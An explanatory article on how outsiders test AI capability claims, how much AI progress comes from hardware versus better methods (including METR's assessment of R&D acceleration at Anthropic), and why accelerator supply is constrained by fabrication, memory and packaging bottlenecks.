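# AI chips, AI progress and the testing of capability claims

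## What is a capability claim, and where does testing it use compute?

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do something, at some level of success, under some conditions. AI developers publish such claims with nearly every new model, usually as scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. Customers use these scores to compare products, and researchers and governments use them to judge how fast the technology is moving. Building and testing a model both take compute, or calculation, which can be measured in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or money. This compute comes from AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic of AI. They are expensive and in short supply, so outsiders' ability to check a developer's claim depends partly on their access to chips, though how much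 it depends on this varies greatly between claims.

### Checking one score

The American developer Anthropic announced two models on November 9, 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic reports in the results table on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that Fable scored 74.6% on a benchmark called Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. Researchers at Stanford University lead the benchmark, and working scientists contributed its 70 tasks from their own research. One task is to sort 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, using satellite images. Another is to prove an inequality in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Terminal-Bench, the project behind the benchmark, received 920 proposals for the 70 places.

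An outsider who wants to check the 74.6% first needs access to the model. Fable 5.2 is a closed model, so it runs only where Anthropic allows, and a tester reaches it over the internet through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic charges by the token, a word-like piece of text, at $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. The tester needs an account and a budget but no accelerators of their own.

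The API does not always return answers from the model under test. Anthropic's safeguards flag many questions about biology and cybersecurity, which a weaker model then answers instead of Fable. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, the testing company Vals AI reported that the earlier Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a related benchmark of computer tasks. The score fell to 79.03% when tasks in which a substitute model had helped were counted as failures. Testers can also lose access to a model altogether. Fable 5 was unavailable when Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ranked it first on its index in June 2026.

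Next the outsider runs the tasks. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. The model reads the task, issues a command, reads the result and continues until it submits its work. Terminal-Bench publishes its tasks and a program called Harbor that starts the whole run with one command. The choice of scaffold can change the score. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists Fable 5 at 83.1% in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, and 80.4% in a plainer one, a gap small enough to be chance. The research group Epoch AI reported larger effects in *Why benchmarking is hard*, where switching scaffolds changed results on a well-known coding benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Removing the tools can have an even larger effect. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a paper on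 engineering benchmarks, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini dropped from 74% to 38% on a materials-science test without them.

The tester must also choose an effort setting, which in many current models controls how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. Fable 5.1 has five settings, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that going from the lowest to the highest raised the model's output on its set of tests from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million, and its score from 58 to 66. The computer on which the agent works can also affect the result. A task that briefly exceeds its memory allowance can crash when it would otherwise have succeeded, so engineers at Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different resource limits. A score therefore depends on the whole setup, which Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes as the product of model, scaffold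 and token budget (the most text that a model may read and write in one attempt).

Grading takes relatively little compute. Each task in Terminal-Bench-Science comes with its own tests, which check what the agent produced, such as a data file or a proof, in a separate environment from the one where it worked. Some other benchmarks need a second model to do the grading, which adds a little compute and another source of error.

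The outsider then has to repeat each task, because the same model can pass it on one attempt and fail it on the next. The published protocol is three attempts at each of the 70 tasks, or 210 in all. For a score p, the usual standard error is √(p(1 − p)/210). The leaderboard in *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a page by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's sponsors, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%. The formula gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points for that score, which matches the margin printed beside it. Halving that margin would take four times as many attempts and about four times the 2.3 billion tokens that Astra's run used.

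Fable 5.1 scores 40% on the leaderboard, which uses outside runs, but 52.6% in Anthropic's own. If Anthropic made as many attempts as the outsiders did, the standard error of the difference is about 4.8 points, so a gap of 12.6 points is unlikely to be luck. For Claude Opus 5.5 the gap is reversed, with 63.3% on the leaderboard and 58.7% from Anthropic, and chance could easily produce that. The two parties evidently ran the test slightly differently. Under the standard protocol of 210 attempts, 156 successes make 74.3% and 157 make 74.8%, so Anthropic's figure of 74.6% can't be a plain average. Anthropic must have used a different number of attempts or tasks, or weighted them differently.

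Safeguards probably don't explain the gap on Fable 5.1. They can lower a score, because a tester who does not switch on the substitute model gets a refusal, which counts as a failure. But biology safeguards should lower scores most in the life sciences, and Fable 5.1 scored 38.6% there, only slightly below its overall 40%. The gap could instead come from the scaffold, the test machine or the details of the protocol, and the published scores are not enough to separate their effects. Without Anthropic's exact set-up, even unlimited chips would not help an outsider find the cause.

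### Chips, tokens and models

All the heavy calculation in this example ran on accelerators in someone else's data centre. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's GPUs, which were developed from graphics chips. Google has its TPUs and Amazon its Trainium chips. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and a typical AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading chips, mostly in Taiwan.

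The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at roughly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so a chip three times as fast counts as three. The world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch released *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The unit leaves out memory and the connections between chips, both of which affect how much of the peak speed a user gets.

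Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, over weeks of calculation on thousands of chips. Inference is running the finished model, whether to reply to a customer or to attempt a benchmark task. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million, while GPT-6 Astra's run on Terminal-Bench-Science cost $4,997, less than a ten-thousandth of that.

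How much inference a test takes depends mostly on its form. In a static benchmark, such as Humanity's Last Exam with its 2,500 expert questions, the model gives one answer to each question. An agent benchmark such as Terminal-Bench-Science has far fewer items, but the model works through many steps on each and rereads its earlier work along the way. Astra's total is about 33 million tokens per task. The same name can also cover different tests. Anthropic reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, but Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* uses only the 2,158 questions without images, so its scores can't confirm or refute Anthropic's figure.

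The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, a Chinese model from the summer of 2026, has 304 billion parameters and is a 167-gigabyte download, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted. That is slightly more than the memory of two standard H100s. Most users instead pay hosting companies by the token to use such models, but errors by the host can distort a test. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosts, some cut answers short or returned nothing, and one did not receive the effort setting correctly, so a model performed identically at all three levels. A tester with enough accelerators could avoid the hosts and control every setting, but would have to install the model correctly.

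### Six kinds of claim

A benchmark score is one kind of capability claim. The simplest kind is that a particular output is correct. Anthropic reports that its new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, meaning they rewrote it in a form that a proof checker can verify line by line. Anyone with the file can run the checker on ordinary computers, however much compute the models used to write it. But no one can tell from the finished proof whether the work took 30 hours.

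Claims that a model can or cannot do something when given enough effort differ from benchmark scores in how the tester's budget affects them. One verified success establishes that a model can do something, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed with that scaffold and token budget. Someone with a larger budget may get a different result. Safety claims are often negative, for example that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, so the tester's budget affects the conclusion itself, whereas in a benchmark run it mostly affects the margin of error.

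Two further kinds of claim concern training. A developer or an academic group may claim that a new method is k times more efficient, meaning that it reaches the same level of capability with 1/k of the training compute. Testing this requires training models with both the old and new methods and comparing how much compute each needed; questioning a finished model is not enough. The other kind is a forecast that, with more compute, the next system will be able to do something no present system can. Researchers can extrapolate a trend from small models, but they cannot test the forecast directly until someone builds the system.

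The remaining kind of claim concerns models that outsiders cannot use. A laboratory may state that an unreleased system solved a problem or passed a safety test. Mythos 5.2 is partly available, because Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 without the strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lists its score on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, as 76.3%, and notes that each laboratory's score on that test is based on its own unique tasks. Repeating the run would therefore require both access to the model and those tasks, whatever the tester's budget.

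| Kind of claim | Example | What a check takes |
|---|---|---|
| An output is correct | A proof written by a model is valid | Almost no compute |
| A model scores x on a test | Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science | Inference compute |
| A model can or cannot do y when given enough effort | A model cannot break into a certain computer network | Inference compute, sometimes a great deal |
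| A training method is k times more efficient | A new method reaches the old level with a third of the compute | Training compute |
| More compute will bring a new ability | A model with ten times the training compute will run a research project alone | Training compute, possibly more than anyone has yet used |
| An unreleased model has some property | A laboratory's internal model passed a safety test | Access that no chip purchase provides |

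The table lists the main requirement for testing each kind of claim, but a real claim can have several. Checking a closed model's score requires permission as well as inference compute, as the check on Fable 5.2 did. A press release may also combine several kinds of claim, for instance by presenting one correct proof as a sign of what the next, larger model will do.

### Who would need the chips?

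The question of whether testing capability claims requires more AI chips can be read in two ways. The first is whether outside testers, such as universities, government institutes and testing companies, need more accelerators than they have to check developers' claims. If a model is already on sale, the chips that run it are in place, and a tester pays for a share of their time. Such a tester may lack money or permission long before it lacks hardware. It may also pay less than the full price. Anthropic, Google and several other developers gave API credits for the Terminal-Bench-Science leaderboard, which saves the testers money but leaves them partly dependent on the companies they are testing.

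On the other reading, the question is whether developers must build larger systems to find out what scaling yields, since they do not know in advance what a model trained with much more compute will be able to do. Epoch AI reports that a frontier project takes tens to hundreds of thousands of accelerators, so buying chips can be part of the experiment for a developer, though it never is for someone who checks a published score. The developer also ends up with a product to sell, so an observer can learn little from the size of its orders about how much of the hardware the test itself required.

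## How much of AI progress comes from more hardware?

AI developers can build a more capable model by training it with more compute, or by finding methods that get more capability from the same compute. Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute, equal to A × C, where C is the training compute, counted in operations, and A is the algorithmic efficiency, measured against the methods of some starting year.

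Suppose a developer's training compute grows fourfold in a year and its methods become six times as efficient. Its next model has 24 times the effective compute of the last one, so matching it with the old methods would take 24 times as many operations as the last model used. Because the two factors multiply, analysts use a logarithmic scale to divide the credit between them. A fourfold increase is two doublings and a sixfold increase is about 2.6, so hardware supplies 2 of the 4.6 doublings, or 44%. A logarithmic scale is also suitable because test results tend to improve by similar amounts each time training compute doubles.

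Epoch AI's long-run trend shows compute for the largest training runs growing roughly fivefold a year, slightly faster than in this example. That rate would raise hardware's share to 47%. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary much more, so the choice among them changes the share much more.

### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency from how much less training compute a newer model needs to match an older one, so their estimates depend on what they count as a match and which models they compare.

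In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues published a widely used estimate of how quickly the methods behind language models improved from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months, which means methods became a little under three times as efficient each year. Pueyo (2026) relies on the same figure in *The $100M Worker*.

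Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, arrive at about 3.5-fold in a different way. They use the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and employs Becker. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need to do them. Models in the same family, such as the three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, share nearly the same methods but differ in training compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute on the time horizon. Time horizons have grown over the years by more than the rise in compute explains, and the rest of the growth comes from better methods.

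The figure of sixfold in the example comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Single benchmarks are poor tools for long comparisons because each covers only a narrow range of ability. OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was far more capable. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with one formula:

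score = σ(s × (c − d))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, yet the estimated capability of the best models rises in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year, which is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

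Benchmark scores probably give a higher estimate than text prediction because they reflect more kinds of improvement. Teaching a finished text predictor to reason through problems or use tools raises its scores, but the 2024 paper's measure misses most of that gain. The newer estimate also covers later years, when more people and money went into research. Its main weakness is that it reduces all abilities to a single number. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so a different mix of benchmarks could produce a different rate.

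Much higher estimates, from 16-fold to 60-fold a year, measure only how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after the first model reaches it. The result depends heavily on how efficient that first model was. The highest figures are largely due to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, which observers widely believe used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model used five times as much compute as the best methods of its day required, and those methods then improved sixfold in a year, the measured gain is thirtyfold. Later developers can also train on text written by stronger models, and their own totals leave out the compute those models used.

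The high estimates may still be accurate for how fast a smaller company can catch up with Grok 3. But they are a poor guide to how fast the best methods improve, and the lower estimates are more relevant there. With training compute growing fourfold a year, the estimates imply the following shares of AI progress from hardware.

| Source or method | Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Hardware's share |
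|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 12-fold | 56% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 14-fold | 53% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 24-fold | 44% |
| Catching up, low estimate | 16-fold | 64-fold | 33% |
| Catching up, high estimate | 60-fold | 240-fold | 25% |

The price of running a model that achieves a given score has been falling, but it depends on chips and competition as well as methods, so it can't be used to measure algorithmic efficiency.

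### Gains after pretraining

Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so these calculations rest partly on guesses about training runs. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published some of the company's internal figures on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed a common speed limit for the industry based on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures its errors, so lower is better. *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, reports that OpenAI had shared how its own pretraining had improved over time and asked others to do the same.

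Kaplan compared pretraining loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that Epoch AI built on the Rosetta Stone method. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives these figures from the post for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, appeared. At that rate, 22 points is about a year and a half of progress. The comparison is loose because the two indices are not identical, but their scores for o1 and o3 agree to within about two points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest pretraining loss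 of the four models but scored below both o1 and o3, so a limit on pretraining loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of this pattern, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss.

Kaplan attributes the gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, such as writing code, and receives a reward when it succeeds. This stage can add a great deal of capability without changing the pretraining loss, but it also uses compute because the model has to make many attempts at each task. Nearly equal losses therefore show that better pretraining did not produce the gain, though total training compute may still have increased.

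Reasoning models also use more inference compute, since they write much more text per answer. Effective compute as defined above leaves this out. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that developers scaled up inference, relied more on reinforcement learning and introduced reasoning text within the same few months, which makes it hard to separate the effects. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a speed-up on its index to around that time, in April 2024, and finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after as in the two years before. One measure in Epoch AI's analysis, WeirdML V2, showed no such change. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting on which recent reinforcement learning has not focused. That fits the view that reinforcement learning caused much of the speed-up, at least on the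 kinds of task that developers trained for.

If rapid growth in reinforcement learning caused part of the gain, that part may not last. A developer can multiply a small item in its compute budget many times over, but not a large one. For this reason, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending.

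Kaplan's figure for total compute is more directly relevant to hardware's share. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. One H100 running at its peak rate would need about 1,600 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 20,000 H100s would need about a month. Real training runs fall short of the peak rate, so they need more chips or more time. A run of 10^26 operations is large, but well below what outsiders expected for the newest models. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, includes a guess that this model took about 10^27 operations to train, and describes that as roughly in line with Epoch AI's trend. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it takes about 17 months to grow from 10^26 to 10^27 operations.

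The two figures do not strictly conflict, because Kaplan wrote about most models and Mythos may be an exception. But Kaplan added that some of the models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. If analysts have overestimated the compute of recent models in particular, they have underestimated how fast methods improved, and hardware's share is lower than the 44% in the example. Kaplan concluded that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years.

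Outsiders cannot check this claim against Anthropic's training records, and Kaplan was arguing against a rule that would have constrained the company. But the claim agrees with what some independent researchers had observed a year earlier. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) said that the year's gains had come largely without larger training runs. Over roughly ten months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from about 5% to 25%, and the best score on FrontierMath from about 10% to 25%.

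### METR's study of Anthropic

When Mythos Preview appeared, outsiders could not tell whether its strong results came from better methods or from an unusually large training run, because only Anthropic had the data on its training compute. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought the results might be due to a jump in training compute that Anthropic might not be able to sustain. *Over eight months of progress in two* considered the same possibility, in which case progress would slow again with later models.

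Anthropic then opened its records to METR, which assessed them from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its findings on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could examine test scores of unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Mowshowitz quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors).

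METR's central measurement is how fast AECI scores rose across successive Anthropic models. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it included models that had not yet been released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October. Anyone looking only at released models would have seen less of the acceleration.

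METR's overall judgement is more cautious than the confidence interval. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could well be 1.3 or 3 times. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute may have kept growing as before and still contributed to progress, but its contribution did not rise when progress sped up, so its share must have fallen. If hardware supplied 44% of progress at the old rate and its contribution stayed constant while the total doubled, it now supplies 22%. With METR's outer values for the speedup, factors of 1.3 and 3, the share would be 34% or 15%. The calculation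 assumes that AECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, which may not hold exactly.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain and that other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely makes contributions on its own. The direct evidence on how much it helps is weak. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers little weight because people had answered with little thought and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. METR's *Notes* summarise a more careful attempt by Thomas Kwa of METR in July 2026. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times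 as much code per day as before AI, and Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies individual researchers' productivity more than doubled.

If AI assistance is the main cause of the speed-up, chips still matter because the assistants run on them. METR's finding rules out training compute as the source, but not inference compute. A laboratory with more chips can run more copies of its models for its researchers.

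METR writes that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. In exchange for access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the exact causes would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster.

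METR has some independence from Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though developers give it access to models and free tokens. On the same day, METR also published a review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic could redact METR's evidence but not its conclusions, which makes the headline result more credible than a company's own announcement.

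METR also lists reasons why the result might be wrong in either direction, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Anthropic's early growth, from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. In the other direction, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and AECI has at times understated the practical effects of new models. The study also covers only one company, and the balance of compute and methods may have been different at OpenAI and Google.

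### Research also runs on chips

Progress in methods depends partly on hardware, because researchers find better methods through experiments that use compute. They train many small models with different designs and data, compare the results, and test the most promising ideas again at larger scale. Kaplan, who credits methods with most of the recent gains, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company with fewer chips would therefore train smaller models and probably also find fewer improvements.

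Whitfill and colleagues turned this reply into a mathematical model. In its first equation, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute through some function F:

Y = F(A × C)

The second equation describes how researchers find better methods. E is experimental compute, and λ and β are positive constants:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

More experiments bring faster progress, but a positive β means that proportional improvements get harder to find as methods get better. To keep efficiency growing at a steady percentage rate, experimental compute must grow fast enough to offset that difficulty. In the long run, the growth rate of efficiency (A) settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute (E). If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rates of efficiency, effective compute and time horizons are all proportional to the growth rate of total research compute, so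 halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

The model gives a very different result from simple accounting. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold, and simple accounting attributes 53% of that growth to hardware. If compute growth fell to twofold a year, half as many doublings, and methods kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would still grow sevenfold. In the model, the hardware slowdown also reduces efficiency growth to about 1.9-fold, so effective compute grows only 3.7-fold.

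In OpenAI's spending forecasts, compute keeps growing at nearly its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under these forecasts, the model projects that AI systems would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, four years later than if the old trend continued. For completing them 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for harder goals because more of the progress towards them would fall in the slow period.

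To test part of the model, the authors compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If F is a power law, plotting the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. This rose to 95% when the authors corrected for differences in how efficiently the language models had used their training compute. Such differences arise because, for example, all Llama sizes were trained on the same amount of text. The lines flattened slightly at the top, and the authors do not consider the evidence decisive.

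This test supports the first equation but provides little evidence about the second, on which the forecast of a slowdown depends. It shows what happens when a developer applies the same methods to more compute, but not whether developers with less compute for experiments would have found fewer improvements. The historical record doesn't settle that either, because compute, spending and the number of researchers all grew quickly over the same years, and any of them could have driven the progress in methods.

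The model also assumes that time horizons have grown at a constant rate, which no longer fits recent data well. Epoch AI applied the same kind of analysis to METR's time horizons and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. The speed-up at Anthropic is a larger problem for the model. If capabilities advance twice as fast without faster growth in training compute, something else changed. Experimental compute could have grown faster, which would fit the model, and METR's public statement about causes mentions training compute but not experimental compute. But METR attributes the speed-up to AI use, so it is more likely that the model leaves out research labour.

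Whitfill and colleagues discuss this possibility in an appendix, where efficiency growth depends on a weighted average of growth in experimental compute and growth in labour. Including human labour changes little, because companies that slow their spending on chips will probably slow their hiring too, but AI labour can keep growing because each new model can make the whole research staff more productive. In the extreme case, known as a software-only singularity, AI systems improve the methods that produce better AI systems, and progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The main model assumes this does not happen, and they say that it would stop being accurate once such a process began.

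How much a chip shortage would slow progress depends on how well AI labour can replace experiments. Better AI assistants may choose more informative experiments and waste fewer runs, so a laboratory could do more with the chips it has. But if an idea has to be tried at large scale to find out whether it works, even fast researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips. METR looked for such a limit at Anthropic and found no sign that a shortage of experimental compute, training compute, data or new ideas would seriously slow progress in the following 12 months. METR is not confident in that assessment, which changed several times as its researchers saw more data, and Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of the possible limits.

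## Why are accelerators scarce, and who controls the supply?

Leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more accelerators than they can buy, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Demand has grown even faster, and production can't catch up quickly because several steps each depend on three or fewer companies, which often need years to add capacity.

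### From design to finished chip

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the world's AI chips. Other companies can start designing chips fairly easily, since they need engineers but no factory, and many hire a partner for part of the work. Google has long worked with Broadcom, and Amazon with Marvell. Broadcom and Marvell hold roughly 95% of the market for such help, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). But designers commit to a manufacturing process one to three years before a chip goes on sale, according to the market researcher TrendForce in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺*. If one manufacturer lacks capacity, a designer therefore can't simply take the same chip to another.

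In the next step, fabrication, a factory builds the circuits on 12-inch silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into dozens of dies. The logic die is the part of an accelerator that does the arithmetic. Current accelerators use the "5-nanometre" and newer "3-nanometre" generations of the process. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts TSMC's share of this advanced capacity at about 90%. TrendForce considers TSMC the only 3-nanometre supplier for now, because Samsung and Intel have fallen behind.

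TSMC has to build and equip new cleanrooms before it can make more wafers, and it started late. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. In March 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to need at least two more years to fully meet demand, as reported in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026).

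The most complex equipment in those cleanrooms is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which etches features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes it. Chipmaking equipment in general can now take eight months to arrive, compared with three to six months before, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. By July 2026 TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first planned.

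An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Maruccia reports in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* that SK Hynix has more than half of the market and that most new factories will not open before 2027 or 2028. The three companies can also convert lines that make ordinary memory for phones and computers, but HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity.

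The last major step is advanced packaging, which joins the logic dies and the memory stacks into one unit. TSMC does this for virtually all high-end accelerators with a technique called CoWoS. Packaging has expanded faster than the other steps. TSMC's monthly capacity rose from around 15,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 two years later, according to Epoch. Estimates for the end of 2026 range from 90,000 to 130,000. *TSMC CoWoS* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) gives the higher figure and relays Taiwanese press reports that capacity will double again by the end of 2028.

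Intel has a rival packaging technique, EMIB-T. Taiwanese analysts expect it to add the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month in 2027, so it can relieve TSMC only slightly at first. TSMC makes advanced chips in Arizona but has to fly the wafers to Taiwan because all its packaging lines are there.

Even with enough capacity at every step, an order takes months to fill. Epoch assumes that a logic die leaves the factory about ten weeks before the finished accelerator is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Testing takes longer with each generation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly need three to four times as long on test equipment as the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the new Rubin chips may need up to seven times as long.

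### Which step limits output?

To find the bottleneck, Epoch AI estimated what share of the world's supply of each component went into AI chips in 2025. It multiplied the number of chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon produced by the components in each chip, then divided by total supply. The four designers used over 90% of advanced packaging and of high-bandwidth memory by value, but about 12% of advanced logic. Epoch's more detailed quarterly calculation gives slightly lower figures.

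| Component | Four designers, 2025 | Nvidia alone, 2024 | Nvidia alone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 10% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 87% | 53.4% | 58.5% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 90% | 45.6% | 69.3% |

These shares matter because a designer can get more of a component either by outbidding other users or by waiting for new capacity. Designers can outbid many phone and computer makers for advanced wafers when AI chips take only a tenth of them, but when AI chips already take nine-tenths of the memory, almost all further growth has to come from new production.

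Packaging was the tightest step at the start of 2025, when the four designers used 99% of TSMC's capacity. Their share fell to around 84% for the rest of the year as TSMC added lines, and memory became the main constraint, partly because newer chips carry much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, against 80 on the original H100. The memory shortage outside China would have been worse if US export restrictions from December 2024 had not cut China's use of high-bandwidth memory.

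The supply of logic wafers tightened in 2026, when Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all moved major chips to TSMC's 3-nanometre process at about the same time. SemiAnalysis estimated that AI took just under 60% of the wafers from this process in 2026 and would take 86% in 2027. These figures suggest that AI chip designers have much less capacity left to take from phone makers, although they are not comparable with Epoch's 10%, which also covers the larger 5-nanometre supply. SemiAnalysis calculated that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones would be enough to make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, if there were enough memory for them.

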